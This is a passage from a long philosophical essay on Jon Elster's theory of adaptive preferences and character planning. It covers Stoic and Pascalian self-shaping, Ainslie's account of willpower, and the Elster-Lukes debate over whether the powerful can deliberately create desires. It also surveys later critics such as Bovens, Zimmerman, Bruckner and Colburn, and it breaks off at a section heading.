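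Elster doesn't think more learning is always better. If a government let people try out ways of life without committing themselves, their eventual choices would be better informed. But if it brought children up in the countryside every other year, Elster thinks they would have "less substance as persons", an observation he owes largely to the philosopher Bernard Williams. A person with any character has some attachments they didn't reach by sampling the alternatives. This is slightly at odds with his suspicion of wants that people pick up from their circumstances, since a child who grows up in only one place gets those attachments in much the same way.

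### The Stoic, Buddhist and Spinozist models

Elster takes his models of character planning from Stoicism, Buddhism and Spinoza. He also mentions two related modern ideas: psychological theories of self-control and the economist Thomas Schelling's "egonomics", the study of how people manage their own behaviour as if it were someone else's.

The Stoics taught people to separate what is in their power from what isn't, and to train themselves to care only about what is. Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, put more trust in understanding, arguing that an emotion has much less power over a person who sees clearly what caused it. Buddhist teachers go further than either and treat craving itself as the source of suffering, so getting what one craves doesn't end the suffering.

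Elster also uses these traditions to complete his reply to Isaiah Berlin about freedom. Losing a desire through conditioning doesn't make anyone freer, but Elster is willing to call people free, in the Stoic or Spinozist sense, if they consciously shape themselves to want only what they can get, even when they can get very little.

Elster disagrees with Buddhism about frustration. He cites Leibniz's remark that restlessness is essential to the happiness of creatures, and calls the view that frustration brings only misery "bad psychology". He thinks people planning their characters should aim for the amount of frustration that makes them happiest. Suppose a walker can manage 20 kilometres a day but is miserable because he longs to do 40. If his longing adapts without his noticing, it may drop to 15, and he'll be content but rather bored. If he plans well, he might settle on 22, which he can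 nearly reach and enjoys trying for.

This assumes that the walker can adjust his desires precisely. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster is less confident about this sort of self-management than he was a few years earlier in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, and much of the new book is about the obstacles to it.

### Pascal's advice, and states that come only as by-products

Nobody can start liking something just by deciding to. A planner has to work indirectly, for example by paying attention to its good points or by practising it until it becomes a habit. The best-known advice of this kind comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and religious writer. He imagines an unbeliever who accepts that he has good reason to believe in God, because the possible reward is infinite, but still can't. Pascal tells him to copy people who were once in his position by taking holy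 water, having masses said and behaving in every way as if he believed. Pascal expects this behaviour to quiet the passions that hold the man back, so that in time he comes to believe.

The plan requires the convert to lose sight of how he came to believe in God. If he goes on thinking that he believes only because he judged it profitable, he has no reason to think that God exists, and the belief is unlikely to last. Elster had argued in *Ulysses and the Sirens* that a decision to believe something can succeed only if the person also forgets the decision.

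Pascal's convert therefore complicates the contrast between intention and mere causation. He intends to end up believing, but the belief grows through habit, a process he doesn't direct and, if all goes well, stops noticing. This is character planning because he began the process deliberately. The same process could change the mind of someone who started going to church only because there was nothing else to do on Sundays.

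Some states can't be brought about even by this much planning. Elster devotes a chapter of the book to by-product states, which can result from what people do but not from directly trying to produce them. Sleep is a familiar example, since trying hard to fall asleep tends to keep people awake. Spontaneity is another, because trying to be spontaneous involves watching oneself, which a spontaneous person doesn't do. The psychiatrist Leslie Farber called such attempts "willing what cannot be willed". Elster extends the idea to other people, who can't love someone or be spontaneous on command.

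An indirect method can also fail. In what Elster calls the hammock problem, he rocks himself gently to sleep, but as he drops off he becomes too relaxed to keep rocking, so the hammock stops and he wakes up. Buddhism may face a deeper version of this problem, because someone who wants very much to be rid of wanting seems to have the will to have no will, which Mongin lists among the desires that are contradictory in themselves.

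How much this limits character planning depends on which states really are by-products. People usually can't choose an emotion as they would choose a pastime, but the American psychiatrist George Ainslie points out in *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion* (2021) that actors and confidence tricksters produce emotions reliably, including the physical arousal. Beginners do it by imagining something sad or infuriating. With practice they need less and less of the imagined scene, until they simply choose the emotion. If so, people who can't produce a state at will may sometimes just lack training.

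However, an actor who can weep on stage every evening has learned to produce an episode of grief. Ainslie credits Elster with the distinction between having an emotion now and being disposed to have it. A planner such as the Stoic wants to change his dispositions, so feeling calm for the length of a performance won't satisfy him.

Mongin complains that Elster never settles whether people can bring about by-product states on purpose. Elster sometimes seems to hold that nobody can, and sometimes gives examples of people who do so by a roundabout route. Mongin would have liked him to classify the states first and then ask which of them people can reach. Even a rough classification helps. A sleeping pill produces sleep whether or not the person remembers taking it. Practice can produce belief, but the person has to forget why they practised. Trying to be spontaneous fails for as long as the person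 is still trying. The desires that matter to character planning, such as a taste for leisure or for a simpler life, look more like sleep than like spontaneity. A man who takes up gardening to enjoy his evenings can remember why he took it up and still enjoy them.

### When planning turns into compulsion

Character planning can also work too well. Elster admits that a second-order desire may itself lack autonomy, as in a person "addicted to will-power", but he didn't think such cases were centrally important. Ainslie (1999), writing on the dangers of willpower in a volume on addiction that Elster co-edited, took them much more seriously. His theory explains how a sensible resolution could turn into this kind of addiction.

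The theory starts from Ainslie's model, in which the value of a reward rises steeply as it comes close. In a simple version, a reward worth A, arriving in D days, is worth A/(1 + D) today. Suppose a smoker will have to choose between a cigarette, worth 5 to him, and feeling healthier three days later, worth 10. A week before the choice, he values the cigarette at about 0.63 and feeling healthier at about 0.91, so he resolves to abstain. When the time comes, the values are 5 and 2.5, and he smokes.

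He can defend the resolution by treating today's choice as a precedent. Suppose he believes that whatever he does now he will also do on each of the next nineteen days. He then compares twenty cigarettes, worth about 18.0 to him today, with twenty days of better health, worth about 19.0. He abstains because he now thinks more is at stake, although he still has his cigarettes and likes them as much as ever.

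But now every exception puts the whole series at risk. At his daughter's wedding he refuses a single harmless cigar that he would enjoy, because he fears what smoking it would show about him. If he gives in, he may conclude that the rule has failed. He then stops expecting any of the benefits that kept him away from cigarettes, and he smokes more heavily than if he had never made the rule, so willpower can make an addiction worse. Other people keep the rule and extend it to more pleasures, until they can no longer tell which ones they are refusing for a reason.

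This objection is stronger against rules than against changed tastes. A smoker who had lost his liking for cigarettes wouldn't need a rule, and could accept or refuse the cigar. But Pascal's unbeliever must first act against his inclinations for a long time, and during that time he may have only a rule to guide him. A careful planner therefore needs a way to notice when the rule no longer serves its purpose. Ainslie's account explains how people can fail to notice this, but it doesn't show how often they do, so Elster could still be right that these cases are uncommon.

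### The regress, and autonomy as what is left over

The person addicted to willpower is one example of a more general problem. Imagine a town where women have no chance of a career. A woman who grows up there gradually comes to think that ambition is vulgar, without noticing that she thinks so because she could never act on it. She then finds some ambition left in herself and deliberately gets rid of it. This is character planning because she acted on a second-order desire, but that desire is itself sour grapes.

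So a planned desire is no more autonomous than the intention behind it. She may have planned that intention too, in accordance with a higher desire, but then the same question applies to the higher desire, and eventually we must reach a desire she didn't plan. If unplanned desires can never be autonomous, neither can any desire she builds on them, and nobody has autonomous desires. If unplanned desires can be autonomous, then planning isn't what makes a desire autonomous, and we still don't know what does.

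Elster doesn't solve this. He says he can list many mechanisms that shape wants in a non-autonomous way, but cannot confidently call a want autonomous just because none of them produced it. Autonomy therefore remains whatever is left after excluding the distortions on his list. In the book, he compares it to good judgment, which we can recognise in particular people without being able to define it.

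Autonomous desires, on this account, are those left over once we have listed the ways desires go wrong. If psychologists discover another way, some desires that counted as autonomous will no longer count. This is tolerable if we only want to compare degrees of autonomy, and Elster says he is talking about changes in degree. We can often see that a person who notices their frustration and thinks about it has more control than one who doesn't, even if neither has complete control. But such a comparison doesn't help with the woman in the town. She is reflecting and planning, and she has more control over her remaining ambition than she ever had over the belief that it is vulgar.

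Elster considers two proposals for correcting preferences without asking how they arose. Sen had suggested using people's rankings of their own preferences, which can resolve some puzzles about collective choice. Elster accepts this for some purposes but doubts that it works in general, because the higher ranking can itself adapt, as it did for the woman in the town. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed public discussion, in which citizens would argue until they agreed. Elster objects that agreement takes a long time, and that people in a minority often go along with the majority only because disagreeing is uncomfortable. One would then have to ask how their new preferences arose, as with the fox's.

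Aristotle faced a similar problem about blame. He thought we can't decide whether someone is responsible for what they do just by asking whether they can act differently now, because they may have had a choice earlier and made themselves into someone who can't. Elster cites this as a precedent for looking into the history of desires. The same regress arises here, because we can ask how free that earlier choice was.

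### Callard on wanting what one does not yet understand

The American philosopher Agnes Callard addressed this in *Aspiration* (2018). According to a summary of the book by thiagovscoelho (2023), aspirants reason towards a desire instead of from one. They try to acquire a new desire by recognising the value of something they don't fully understand yet. For instance, someone might take a class on classical music because they suspect there is more in the music than they can hear. They need the class because they can't yet give the reasons that a music lover would give.

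Elster's planner usually knows what he is aiming at. The smoker who wants to lose his craving understands quite well what it would be like not to have it, so it seems natural to trace his plan back to an earlier desire and then ask where that desire came from. Callard instead uses the later stage to judge the earlier one. On her account, a student's vague early interest in music is a first, poor grasp of a value, and the student's later and better grasp is the standard for judging it. The early interest doesn't have to be a fully formed desire that justifies everything afterwards. If Callard is right, the regress doesn't begin, because the justification for the new desire never depended on an older one.

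Aspiration is also a kind of preference change missing from Elster's classification, because it combines learning with a deliberate effort to change. The music student is trying to change and learns something too. A labourer who discovers that he likes the city also learns something, but without trying to change, while the Stoic's deliberate effort to change needn't involve any discovery.

In Callard's account, aspirants can fail. One of her cases is Alcibiades, the Athenian politician who admired Socrates and wanted to care about wisdom as Socrates did. In Plato's *Symposium* he confesses that he gives in to the flattery of the crowd as soon as he leaves Socrates. thiagovscoelho reports that Callard treats him as an irrational aspirant, too dependent on Socrates to commit himself to the new values, and that she thinks people bear a kind of responsibility for their characters because they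 can aspire well or badly.

A sect's recruit can look very much like the music student. He too dimly senses something valuable, relies on a teacher who claims to see it better, and expects to understand his reasons later. If the recruitment succeeds, he will say that he now understands them. Callard can reasonably answer that the student comes to grasp a real value and the recruit doesn't. But this answer requires a view about which things are really valuable, and Elster wanted to judge desires by how they came about so that he wouldn't need one. The same difficulty arises with the woman who thinks ambition vulgar. She may say that she is working towards a modest life whose worth she is only beginning to appreciate. Whether this is aspiration or sour grapes depends partly on whether she is right about modesty.

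## Can the powerful deliberately create desires? Elster against Lukes (1974–2005)

Whether or not the woman who thinks ambition vulgar is right about modesty, her modesty is convenient for other people. Men in her town have less competition for careers, and employers can pay her less, so it is natural to suspect that they helped cause her modesty. In *Power*, the British political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) reprinted a short 1974 book in which he had argued that powerful people can shape desires in this way. He added a reply to Elster, who had criticized the argument in both versions of "Sour grapes".

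### Lukes's third dimension of power

Lukes's 1974 book was part of an argument among American political scientists about how to find out who has power. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven in the 1950s by recording who won disputes over urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl and his followers concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that this method misses the issues that never reach a decision. If tenants complain to one another about their landlords but the council keeps the subject off its agenda, the landlords win without a vote for researchers to study.

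Lukes thought both sides looked for power only where they could observe a conflict. Bachrach and Baratz wanted to find at least a private grievance, and if they found none, they presumed that people agreed with the way things were. But the tenants might have no grievances because someone had shaped what they wanted. Lukes asked whether it isn't "the supreme exercise of power" to give other people the desires one wants them to have, since they then comply without any pressure. He thought the mass media, control of information and the ordinary upbringing of children could all do this, without anything like *Brave New World*.

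Lukes called this the third dimension of power, and it is hard to observe. A tenant whose landlord has shaped her wishes may look just like a tenant who is happy with her flat. Lukes defined power as affecting people in a way contrary to their interests, so he had to say what her interests are when she doesn't recognise them. He suggested looking at what she would choose if she were relatively free of the landlord's power. An early critic pointed out that it is unclear how much of the landlord's power must be removed, or how to rule out a third party's influence.

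Even if we could answer those questions and found that the tenant would want something else if she were free of her landlord, that wouldn't show that the landlord had made her want what she wants now.

### When a benefit can explain a desire

Elster attacked that gap. He agreed that resigned subjects suit their rulers, but warned against "assuming that resignation generally is induced by those who benefit from it". Frustrated subjects would be dangerous for the rulers, but in the 1982 chapter Elster says that the subjects' own discomfort explains why they adapt. They would give up their hopeless desires even if nobody else gained from it.

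Elster also found Lukes's claim ambiguous. It could be a purposive explanation, in which rulers intend their subjects to have certain desires and succeed in producing them. It could also be a functional explanation, in which subjects have certain desires because those desires benefit the rulers, whether or not anyone intended this. Lukes later accepted that his wording allowed both readings.

Functional explanations are easy to propose but hard to justify, because a benefit comes after the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In the London Review of Books, Brian Barry refers readers to *Explaining Technical Change*, another book Elster published in 1983, for Elster's general views on causal, functional and intentional explanation. A functional explanation requires that the benefit somehow help to produce or maintain the behaviour. Suppose that workers in a mill town have given up hoping for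 better wages, and the mill owner profits from their resignation. Here are four ways this might have happened.

| What happened | Does the owner's benefit help to explain the resignation? |
|---|---|
| Strikes failed, and the workers stopped wanting what they couldn't get | No, the benefit is a side effect |
| The owner set out to make them resigned, and succeeded | Yes, because he acted in order to get it |
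| A preacher calmed the workers for religious reasons, and the owner noticed and paid for a second chapel | It explains why the preaching spread, but not why it began |
| Nobody noticed anything, but mills with resigned workers made more money, grew, and hired more people into the same way of life | Yes, through a feedback mechanism |

An observer who sees only a resigned workforce and a prosperous owner can't tell these apart. Elster thought that Lukes's reference to "processes of socialisation" hinted at a functional explanation without supplying a mechanism. This seems a fair criticism of that passage, though Elster's wider campaign against explaining things by their consequences has had a mixed reception. In *Jon Elster’s Sour Grapes*, written thirty-five years after the book, Schliesser admires the work on adaptive preferences but criticizes Elster's rejection of one kind of explanation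 by consequences.

Elster also thought the purposive explanation was implausible. Following Veyne, he wrote in 1982 that rulers can induce useful beliefs and values in their subjects, but only if they aren't deliberately trying to. He argued that the subjects' inner states are by-products from the rulers' point of view, just as spontaneity is when you tell someone to be spontaneous.

### Thompson's Methodists

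In the book, Elster takes an example from *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), by the British historian E. P. Thompson. Methodism, the Protestant movement John Wesley founded in the eighteenth century, grew rapidly in Britain after 1790, and many of its converts were workers. Thompson thought it trained them in discipline and submission, which suited their employers. He wanted to know how one religion could serve both exploiters and exploited. According to *A “Religious Society under Heaven”*, a study of Wesley and Methodist identity, this social ambivalence offended Thompson more than the incoherence of Wesley's doctrines did.

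Thompson gave several reasons why workers accepted it. Sunday schools indoctrinated their children, chapels offered companionship, and people turned to religion in despair after their political hopes had collapsed. Turning to religion in despair is close to sour grapes, since nobody has to plan it. The Sunday schools look more like what Lukes had in mind. Elster didn't deny that indoctrination took place, but he claimed that it succeeded only because the preachers believed what they were preaching. On this view, cynics who gave the same sermons to keep wages down would have failed.

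The example fits the 1982 argument poorly. Converting people meant deliberately changing what they believed and wanted, so if rulers and their helpers could shape desires only unintentionally, the Methodist preachers should have failed. Elster can avoid this objection by limiting his claim to motives. On this view, the preachers wanted to save souls and any docility was a side effect, whereas a preacher who aimed at docility for the employer's sake would not have produced it. This narrower claim is more plausible, but it rules out only insincere attempts, so people could still shape one another's desires on purpose if they meant what they said.

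It is also uncertain how docile the converts became. Thompson repeatedly mentioned radicals who came out of Methodist congregations, and the Methodist Conference, the movement's governing body, worked hard to deal with them. *Evangelical Revival and Society*, a review of the historical writing on the movement, reports Eric Hobsbawm's view that Methodism and political radicalism grew in roughly the same places and at roughly the same time, for similar reasons. Thompson thought instead that religious revivals tended to follow political defeats, which would be some evidence that workers were adapting to lost hopes. If Hobsbawm was right, religion was not simply a substitute for politics, and there may have been less resignation to explain. The review calls the research on Methodism's growth "tantalisingly inconclusive".

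### Whether a persuader has to be sincere

Elster's general claim is that people cannot change what others want by using a message they don't believe themselves. This could be tested, at least in principle. Half of a group of similar congregations could hear a sermon on contentment from a preacher who believes it, and the other half could hear the same sermon from an actor who doesn't. A year later, an observer would record how many people in each half had stopped wanting higher wages.

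Suppose that 30 in every 100 had done so after hearing the believer. If none had done so after hearing the actor, Elster would be right. If the actor had persuaded 20, sincerity would help but wouldn't be necessary, and if he had persuaded 30, it would make no difference. At best, we know only the believer's result from the history of Methodism. If nearly all the preachers were sincere, their success is compatible with any result for the actor. So the Methodists illustrate Elster's claim but don't support it. To support it, he would need examples of insincere preachers who failed under similar conditions.

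The argument from by-products doesn't fill this gap. An order to be spontaneous fails because people hear it. Similarly, a worker may well resist if he finds out that the preacher wants him docile for the owner's benefit. The argument therefore gives us a reason to expect insincerity to fail only when people detect it.

Hiding preachers' insincerity may be difficult for a large movement. Thousands of them would have to keep up the pretence for decades, often for little pay, without anyone giving it away. A movement might therefore need sincere preachers even if a single sermon can persuade without sincerity. This may be the best version of Elster's claim, but it depends on how hard it is to pretend, which will vary between kinds of persuaders. AI systems can persuade people even though it isn't clear that they believe anything, so they test the claim more directly than any case Elster had.

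Employers could also get around the sincerity requirement by having someone else do the preaching. A mill owner could pay a preacher to teach his workers a doctrine that the preacher believes and the owner does not. The workers would hear only the preacher, who is sincere and doesn't know the owner's motive. Elster would be right that the preacher had to be sincere, but the owner would still have deliberately changed his workers' desires.

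### Why manipulation and adaptation both rank below planning

Elster doubted that rulers can manipulate desires, but he was no more tolerant of attempts to do it. In the book, he holds that character planning is more compatible with autonomy than manipulated or adaptive preferences are. His answer to Isaiah Berlin about freedom relies on the same ranking.

This ranks planning above the other two but doesn't say which of those is worse. The argument between Elster and Lukes may hardly matter for judging whether a mill worker's contentment is his own, because the worker didn't shape his desires in either case.

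It matters much more for deciding what to do. If sermons keep the worker resigned, he might start to want more after hearing the other side. If he is resigned because every strike has failed, hearing the other side may only make him miserable, and he will need a real prospect of higher wages before he wants them again. It also matters for blame, since an owner who pays for sermons is responsible for their effects in a way that one who merely profits from despair is not.

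### Lukes's reply

Lukes answered in 2005 that he saw no reason to regard resignation, or belief in norms that harm the believer, as a by-product. Even if nobody can produce spontaneity on command, people may still be able to teach a child to accept a subordinate position. He agreed that anyone who alleges manipulation needs evidence for it.

He also rejected the assumption that power has to be intentional. This was consistent with the 1974 text, which had already said that social arrangements can keep people from raising an issue without anyone choosing that result. He thought people can exercise power by influencing desires even when they do so neither intelligently nor on purpose. The functional reading might then be correct after all, if feedback mechanisms lead subjects to benefit their rulers.

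Lukes's evidence that this happens is mixed. He cites a survey that Sen had used, from 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows were worse off than widowers in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5 per cent of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. If the widows meant what they said, the survey shows how badly people's reports can misrepresent their condition, but it doesn't show who was responsible. The widows might have adapted on their own to knowing they wouldn't get care, or they might have had a lower standard of good health, which would be a difference in belief and not in desire.

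John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869), which Lukes quotes at length, is more useful because it describes a process. Mill gave a purposive explanation when he wrote that men wanted in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one", and used the whole of education to get one. But he also observed that a wife depended on her husband for nearly everything, so women's upbringing came to aim at making them attractive to men. Men, he added, represented meekness as part of being attractive.

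This suggests a feedback mechanism that needs no plan. If men prefer meek wives, parents who want a daughter to marry well have a reason to raise her to be meek. Each man who chooses a meek wife strengthens that reason a little, even if he is thinking only about his own household. The benefit to men helps maintain the upbringing that produces it, which is what Elster asked for. The parents can be entirely sincere. Mill doesn't show how much of women's meekness came about this way, but his account makes it hard to deny that such a mechanism is available.

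Lukes applies much the same standard to writers on his own side. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu held that domination works through habits of body and mind, which people acquire so early that the social order seems natural. Lukes finds this suggestive but asks whether it is more than a metaphor, and he repeats Elster's complaint that Bourdieu's "unconscious strategies" explain very little.

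Both Lukes and Elster also assume that the resignation is real. The political scientist James Scott argued that slaves, serfs and untouchables mostly pretended to accept their position, because open resistance was dangerous. If so, there is no adapted or manipulated desire to explain. Lukes thinks Scott is often right, but notes that his examples come from societies that relied on open coercion, where sincere consent is least likely. Scott also considers whether people who pretend for long enough come to believe what they pretend, and compares this to Pascal's advice to unbelievers. He dismisses the idea, but Lukes sees no reason why the same person couldn't pretend about some things and come to believe others.

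### Power or luck

Some rational choice theorists had reached a position similar to Elster's through different reasoning. Barry, the reviewer of *Sour Grapes*, defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying increases that probability. Suppose a mill owner has an 80 per cent chance of a year without strikes if he does nothing, and an 85 per cent chance if he pays for sermons. His luck is 0.80 and his decisiveness is only 0.05. Keith Dowding calls people "systematically lucky" when the structure of society regularly gives them what they want without their trying. Rulers whose subjects resign themselves without any prompting would be a good example.

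Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that an outcome isn't luck merely because nobody tried to bring it about. If one man owns every mill in the valley, his ordinary way of doing business may be enough to make the workers resigned. Barry's definition compares what happens when the owner tries with what happens when he doesn't. To measure the owner's power, we would also need to know what would happen if he owned only one mill. Lukes and Haglund compare countries in this way. Capitalists everywhere face international competition, but income distribution and welfare provision in Scandinavia differ enough from those elsewhere to show that capitalists' advantages depend partly on political choices.

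Their examples about beliefs and desires are less convincing. They quote the journalist Thomas Frank on working-class voters in Kansas who supported politicians whose policies harmed them, and on a campaign that presented the repeal of the estate tax as help for small farmers, although the very rich gained far more. The campaign deliberately targeted beliefs rather than desires, since the farmers already wanted to keep their farms. Frank also describes voters acting against what he takes to be their interests while others profit, but Elster said this kind of evidence could not establish who had caused what.

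Elster was right that we can't conclude someone manipulated people's desires just because he benefits from them, and Lukes more or less accepts this when he asks for evidence. But Elster didn't show that rulers can't create desires on purpose, and his own theory of sour grapes suggests an easy way to do it. Suppose a landowner wants to keep his labourers from leaving for the city, so he closes the only road. If Elster is right about how people adapt, many of the labourers will gradually stop wanting to go. The landowner hasn't had to persuade anybody, so it makes no difference what he believes.

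Elster's classification has no clear place for this case. The labourers' desires change through an internal process, as in sour grapes, but another person deliberately set that process going, as in manipulation. Lukes would call it an exercise of power, and it is hard to disagree. The landowner takes a risk, though, because some people want a thing more when it is forbidden, and the labourers may well resent him for shutting the road. He would run less risk if he let them think a flood had washed it away.

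## Later attempts to say what separates adaptation from planning (1992–2018)

Imagine two brothers among the labourers behind the closed road. One gradually loses interest in the city without noticing. The other sees that he will never get there and trains himself to enjoy the farm. Elster would call only the second brother's preference planned, and think better of it for that reason. But both brothers want to stay because they can't leave, and it isn't obvious why that should matter less for one than for the other.

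Elster's answer was that the first brother's preference isn't autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because Elster defines autonomy by excluding the bad ways of forming desires and so can't use it to explain why they are bad. Other philosophers had already tried to distinguish adaptation from planning without relying on Elster's notion of autonomy.

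### Bovens on changing the reasons as well

Bovens argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that people who plan their characters end up with coherent preferences, whereas people with sour grapes don't. According to Colburn's summary, the argument depends on the difference between a token, such as this particular job, and a type, such as high-status jobs. In sour grapes, people change their ranking of the tokens without reconsidering the types. In a typical case of character planning, they also change their reasons for the ranking.

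For example, a woman fails to get an important job and can have only a quieter one. She scores jobs out of ten for status and for leisure, and has always given status twice as much weight as leisure.

| Job | Status | Leisure | Total if status counts double | Total if leisure counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The important job she didn't get | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| The quiet job she can have | 3 | 6 | 12 | 15 |
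| Another important job | 7 | 2 | 16 | 11 |
| Another quiet job | 4 | 5 | 13 | 14 |

If she has sour grapes, she now ranks the quiet job above the one she didn't get, but she still gives status double weight. She would advise a friend choosing between the other two jobs to take the important one, which is inconsistent with what she says about her own case. If she has planned her character, she has come to care more about leisure and prefers the quiet job in both pairs.

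One attraction of this proposal is that an observer can apply it without knowing how the preference formed. In *Self-Management*, Bovens describes a friend who used to fly from New York to Boston until her company made her take the train. A year later she likes the train and may say she is glad to be reducing her carbon footprint. Her reasons really have changed if she has also stopped flying on holiday, but probably not if she worries about carbon only on the way to Boston.

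According to Colburn, the philosopher David Zimmerman objected in 2003 that Bovens overlooked important kinds of adaptation by concentrating on the content of preferences. The woman who missed the important job, for example, might adapt so thoroughly that she loses all interest in status, without noticing, and gives leisure double weight in every comparison. Her preferences would then be exactly as coherent as the planner's. The experiments on job offers suggest that unplanned shifts of this kind happen.

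Planning can also leave preferences less coherent than Bovens suggests. A man who deliberately dwells on his wife's good points may still advise his friends to look for quite different qualities. So coherence seems to be a sign of how far a change has gone, not of whether anyone planned it.

Bovens's later work makes it even harder to treat planning as a sign of awareness. In *Self-Management*, he allows that people may manage their own tastes without being conscious of it, that it may take someone else to see what they are doing, and that they may deny it even then.

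### Sandven on causes and intentions

The Norwegian critic Tore Sandven wrote three articles against Elster in the 1990s, the first of them on Elster's contrast between intentional action and pure causality. The contrast is hard to defend as it stands. When the second brother trains himself to enjoy the farm, his intention causes him to practise, and the practice causes the new taste, so his desire is caused just as his brother's is. The first brother's desire also changes partly through his own thinking. He notices that the evenings are pleasant, remembers what his cousin said about city rents, and thinks a little less about leaving. Each step makes sense to him, though he never intends the result.

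In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), the last of the three articles, Sandven denies that adapting one's desires to what one can achieve fundamentally conflicts with being autonomous and rational. He thinks Elster found a conflict because of a defective conception of human experience and rationality, which Sandven also finds in rational choice theory generally.

Suppose a footballer's knees give out at thirty-five, and over the next few years he comes to love coaching, which he would never have tried if he could still play. He didn't plan this and couldn't say when it happened, but it would be strange to tell him that his love of coaching isn't really his own.

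But a mill worker who stops wanting higher wages after every strike has failed also adapts gradually and without a plan. If adaptation and autonomy are compatible in general, we still need to either explain why the mill worker's case is more worrying than the footballer's or accept that it isn't.

Elster could also respond by no longer calling adaptation "causal" and instead distinguishing it from planning by whether the causes include an intention to change one's desires. This version would still wrongly count the footballer as adapting and, worse, would count some very troubling cases as planning.

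### Zimmerman on deliberate self-abnegation

Zimmerman worried that Elster can't distinguish character planning from what he called self-abnegation, in which people with drastically reduced options consciously try to get rid of the desires that make them unhappy.

A slave might conclude that he will never be free. He avoids talk of escape, reminds himself every morning how dangerous life is for runaways, and looks for things to like about the work, until he no longer wishes for freedom. He noticed his frustration, understood it, and acted on a second-order desire. If he has become indifferent between slavery and freedom without preferring slavery, he even passes Elster's preference-reversal test. Elster would have to count him as a planner, like the smoker who trains himself out of a craving.

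Elster might accept this. He was willing to call people free in the Stoic sense even when they could get very little, and the Stoic teacher Epictetus was born a slave. But Elster would then lose much of his case against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. A master whose slaves had all used character planning to become content could point out that their preferences were autonomous and that he was satisfying them.

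Another reply is that the two plans have different purposes. The smoker gives up cigarettes for the sake of his health, which he values more. The slave gives up something he values so that going without it will stop hurting. This difference is real, but if the slave's purpose counted against his plan, it would also count against the plan of a merchant who loses his fortune and deliberately learns to enjoy a simple life. He too is trying to stop a loss from hurting, and most people would admire him for it.

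Bovens makes the more practical point that people can cope too well. Someone who develops simple tastes to live on a very low wage may lose the courage to ask for a raise, and someone who learns to live with an abusive spouse may never call a lawyer. If nothing can change the situation, he thinks adjusting to it seems the best a person can do. By this standard, the slave's plan was a mistake if he had a decent chance of escape but sensible if he had none. That seems roughly right as advice, but we can't tell from his chances of escape whether his contentment is his own.

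### Bruckner on preferences that survive reflection

Donald Bruckner, an American philosopher, defended adaptive preferences in 2009. He argued that many of them are rational, and that we can identify the bad ones by asking whether the person endorses them on reflection. A preference the person endorses is, in his view, as good as any other. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), he added that people must reflect on both the content of the preference and the process that formed it.

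The addition makes the test much harder to pass. A teacher who once failed to get into medical school can easily endorse her love of teaching if she thinks only about teaching. She must also consider that her interest in medicine faded in the months after the rejection, and that she would probably have kept it if she had got in. If she is still glad to be a teacher, Bruckner sees nothing wrong with her preference. Another rejected applicant might have come to look down on doctors, but be embarrassed by that attitude and drop it as soon as he understood why he held it. Elster would call both cases sour grapes, while Bruckner's test has the advantage of distinguishing them.

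His test works less well when the same upbringing has shaped both the preference and the person's reflection on it. The standard example comes from the American philosopher Marilyn Friedman, whom Colburn discusses. A woman grows up believing that a wife should be obedient. She strongly dislikes washing the dishes but wants not to have such disobedient desires, and this second-order desire leads her to suppress the dislike without noticing. If someone explained this to her, she might well be pleased. Friedman thinks the woman would be more autonomous if she trusted her dislike of the dishes and questioned her wish to be obedient.

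Bruckner could reply that the woman needs to reflect more critically, or with more information about how other people live, but then he has to say how much more. Almost any preference will pass if a moment's thought is enough, but very few will, and not even the teacher's, if people have to appreciate every life they might have led.

### Three criteria that Colburn finds in Elster

Ben Colburn, a philosopher at Glasgow, found three ways of distinguishing adaptation from planning in Elster's text, which don't pick out the same cases. He doesn't count overshooting, or the difference between downgrading and upgrading, among them. He reads those as descriptions of what usually happens, and thinks it would be uncharitable to treat them as definitions.

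The first criterion is that adaptation is a causal process, whereas in character planning people consciously shape their own desires. Colburn's objection resembles the one above about the two brothers. Planned desires have causes in every sense that adapted ones do, unless planning escapes physical determinism, and Elster gives no argument that it does.

On the second account, adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. Colburn's counterexamples are hunger and tiredness. People rarely set out to want food or sleep. If forming a desire unconsciously were enough to make it suspect, nearly everyone's desires for food and sleep would threaten their autonomy.

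Elster could answer that he never relied on unconsciousness alone. Sour grapes is also a response to something out of reach, which ordinary hunger isn't. But planning is also a response to what is out of reach. If responding to unavailable options is harmless in the planner, and forming desires unconsciously is harmless in a hungry person, the two may still be harmful together, but Elster needs to explain why, and he doesn't.

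The third criterion is that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas second-order desires shape planned ones. Colburn gives this criterion the most attention because it would connect Elster to an influential theory of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin, building on Harry Frankfurt's work on second-order desires, defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

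Friedman's obedient wife is a counterexample, since a second-order desire shapes her preferences but she is hardly a model of character planning. Colburn adds that her wish to be obedient could itself be adaptive, like the second-order desire of the woman who thought ambition vulgar. Psychologists should be able to investigate whether this happens, but the third criterion leaves them nothing to investigate, because bringing lower desires into line with higher ones counts as planning by definition.

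Colburn also offers a counterexample in the other direction. A woman who is always extremely hungry deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. He says that a strong first-order desire is shaping her other desires, yet this is plainly planning. The case is weaker than Friedman's because wanting to like cheap food is a desire about what to desire, even if she has it only because she is hungry. Elster could count it as a second-order desire and keep his criterion.

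According to Colburn, the deeper difficulty is that nobody has explained why higher-order desires should have authority over lower ones. Critics of Dworkin keep producing counterexamples and his defenders keep making small repairs, in what Colburn calls "a baroque fugue". Colburn suspects that the theory tacitly relies on some other idea of autonomy.

### Covert influence

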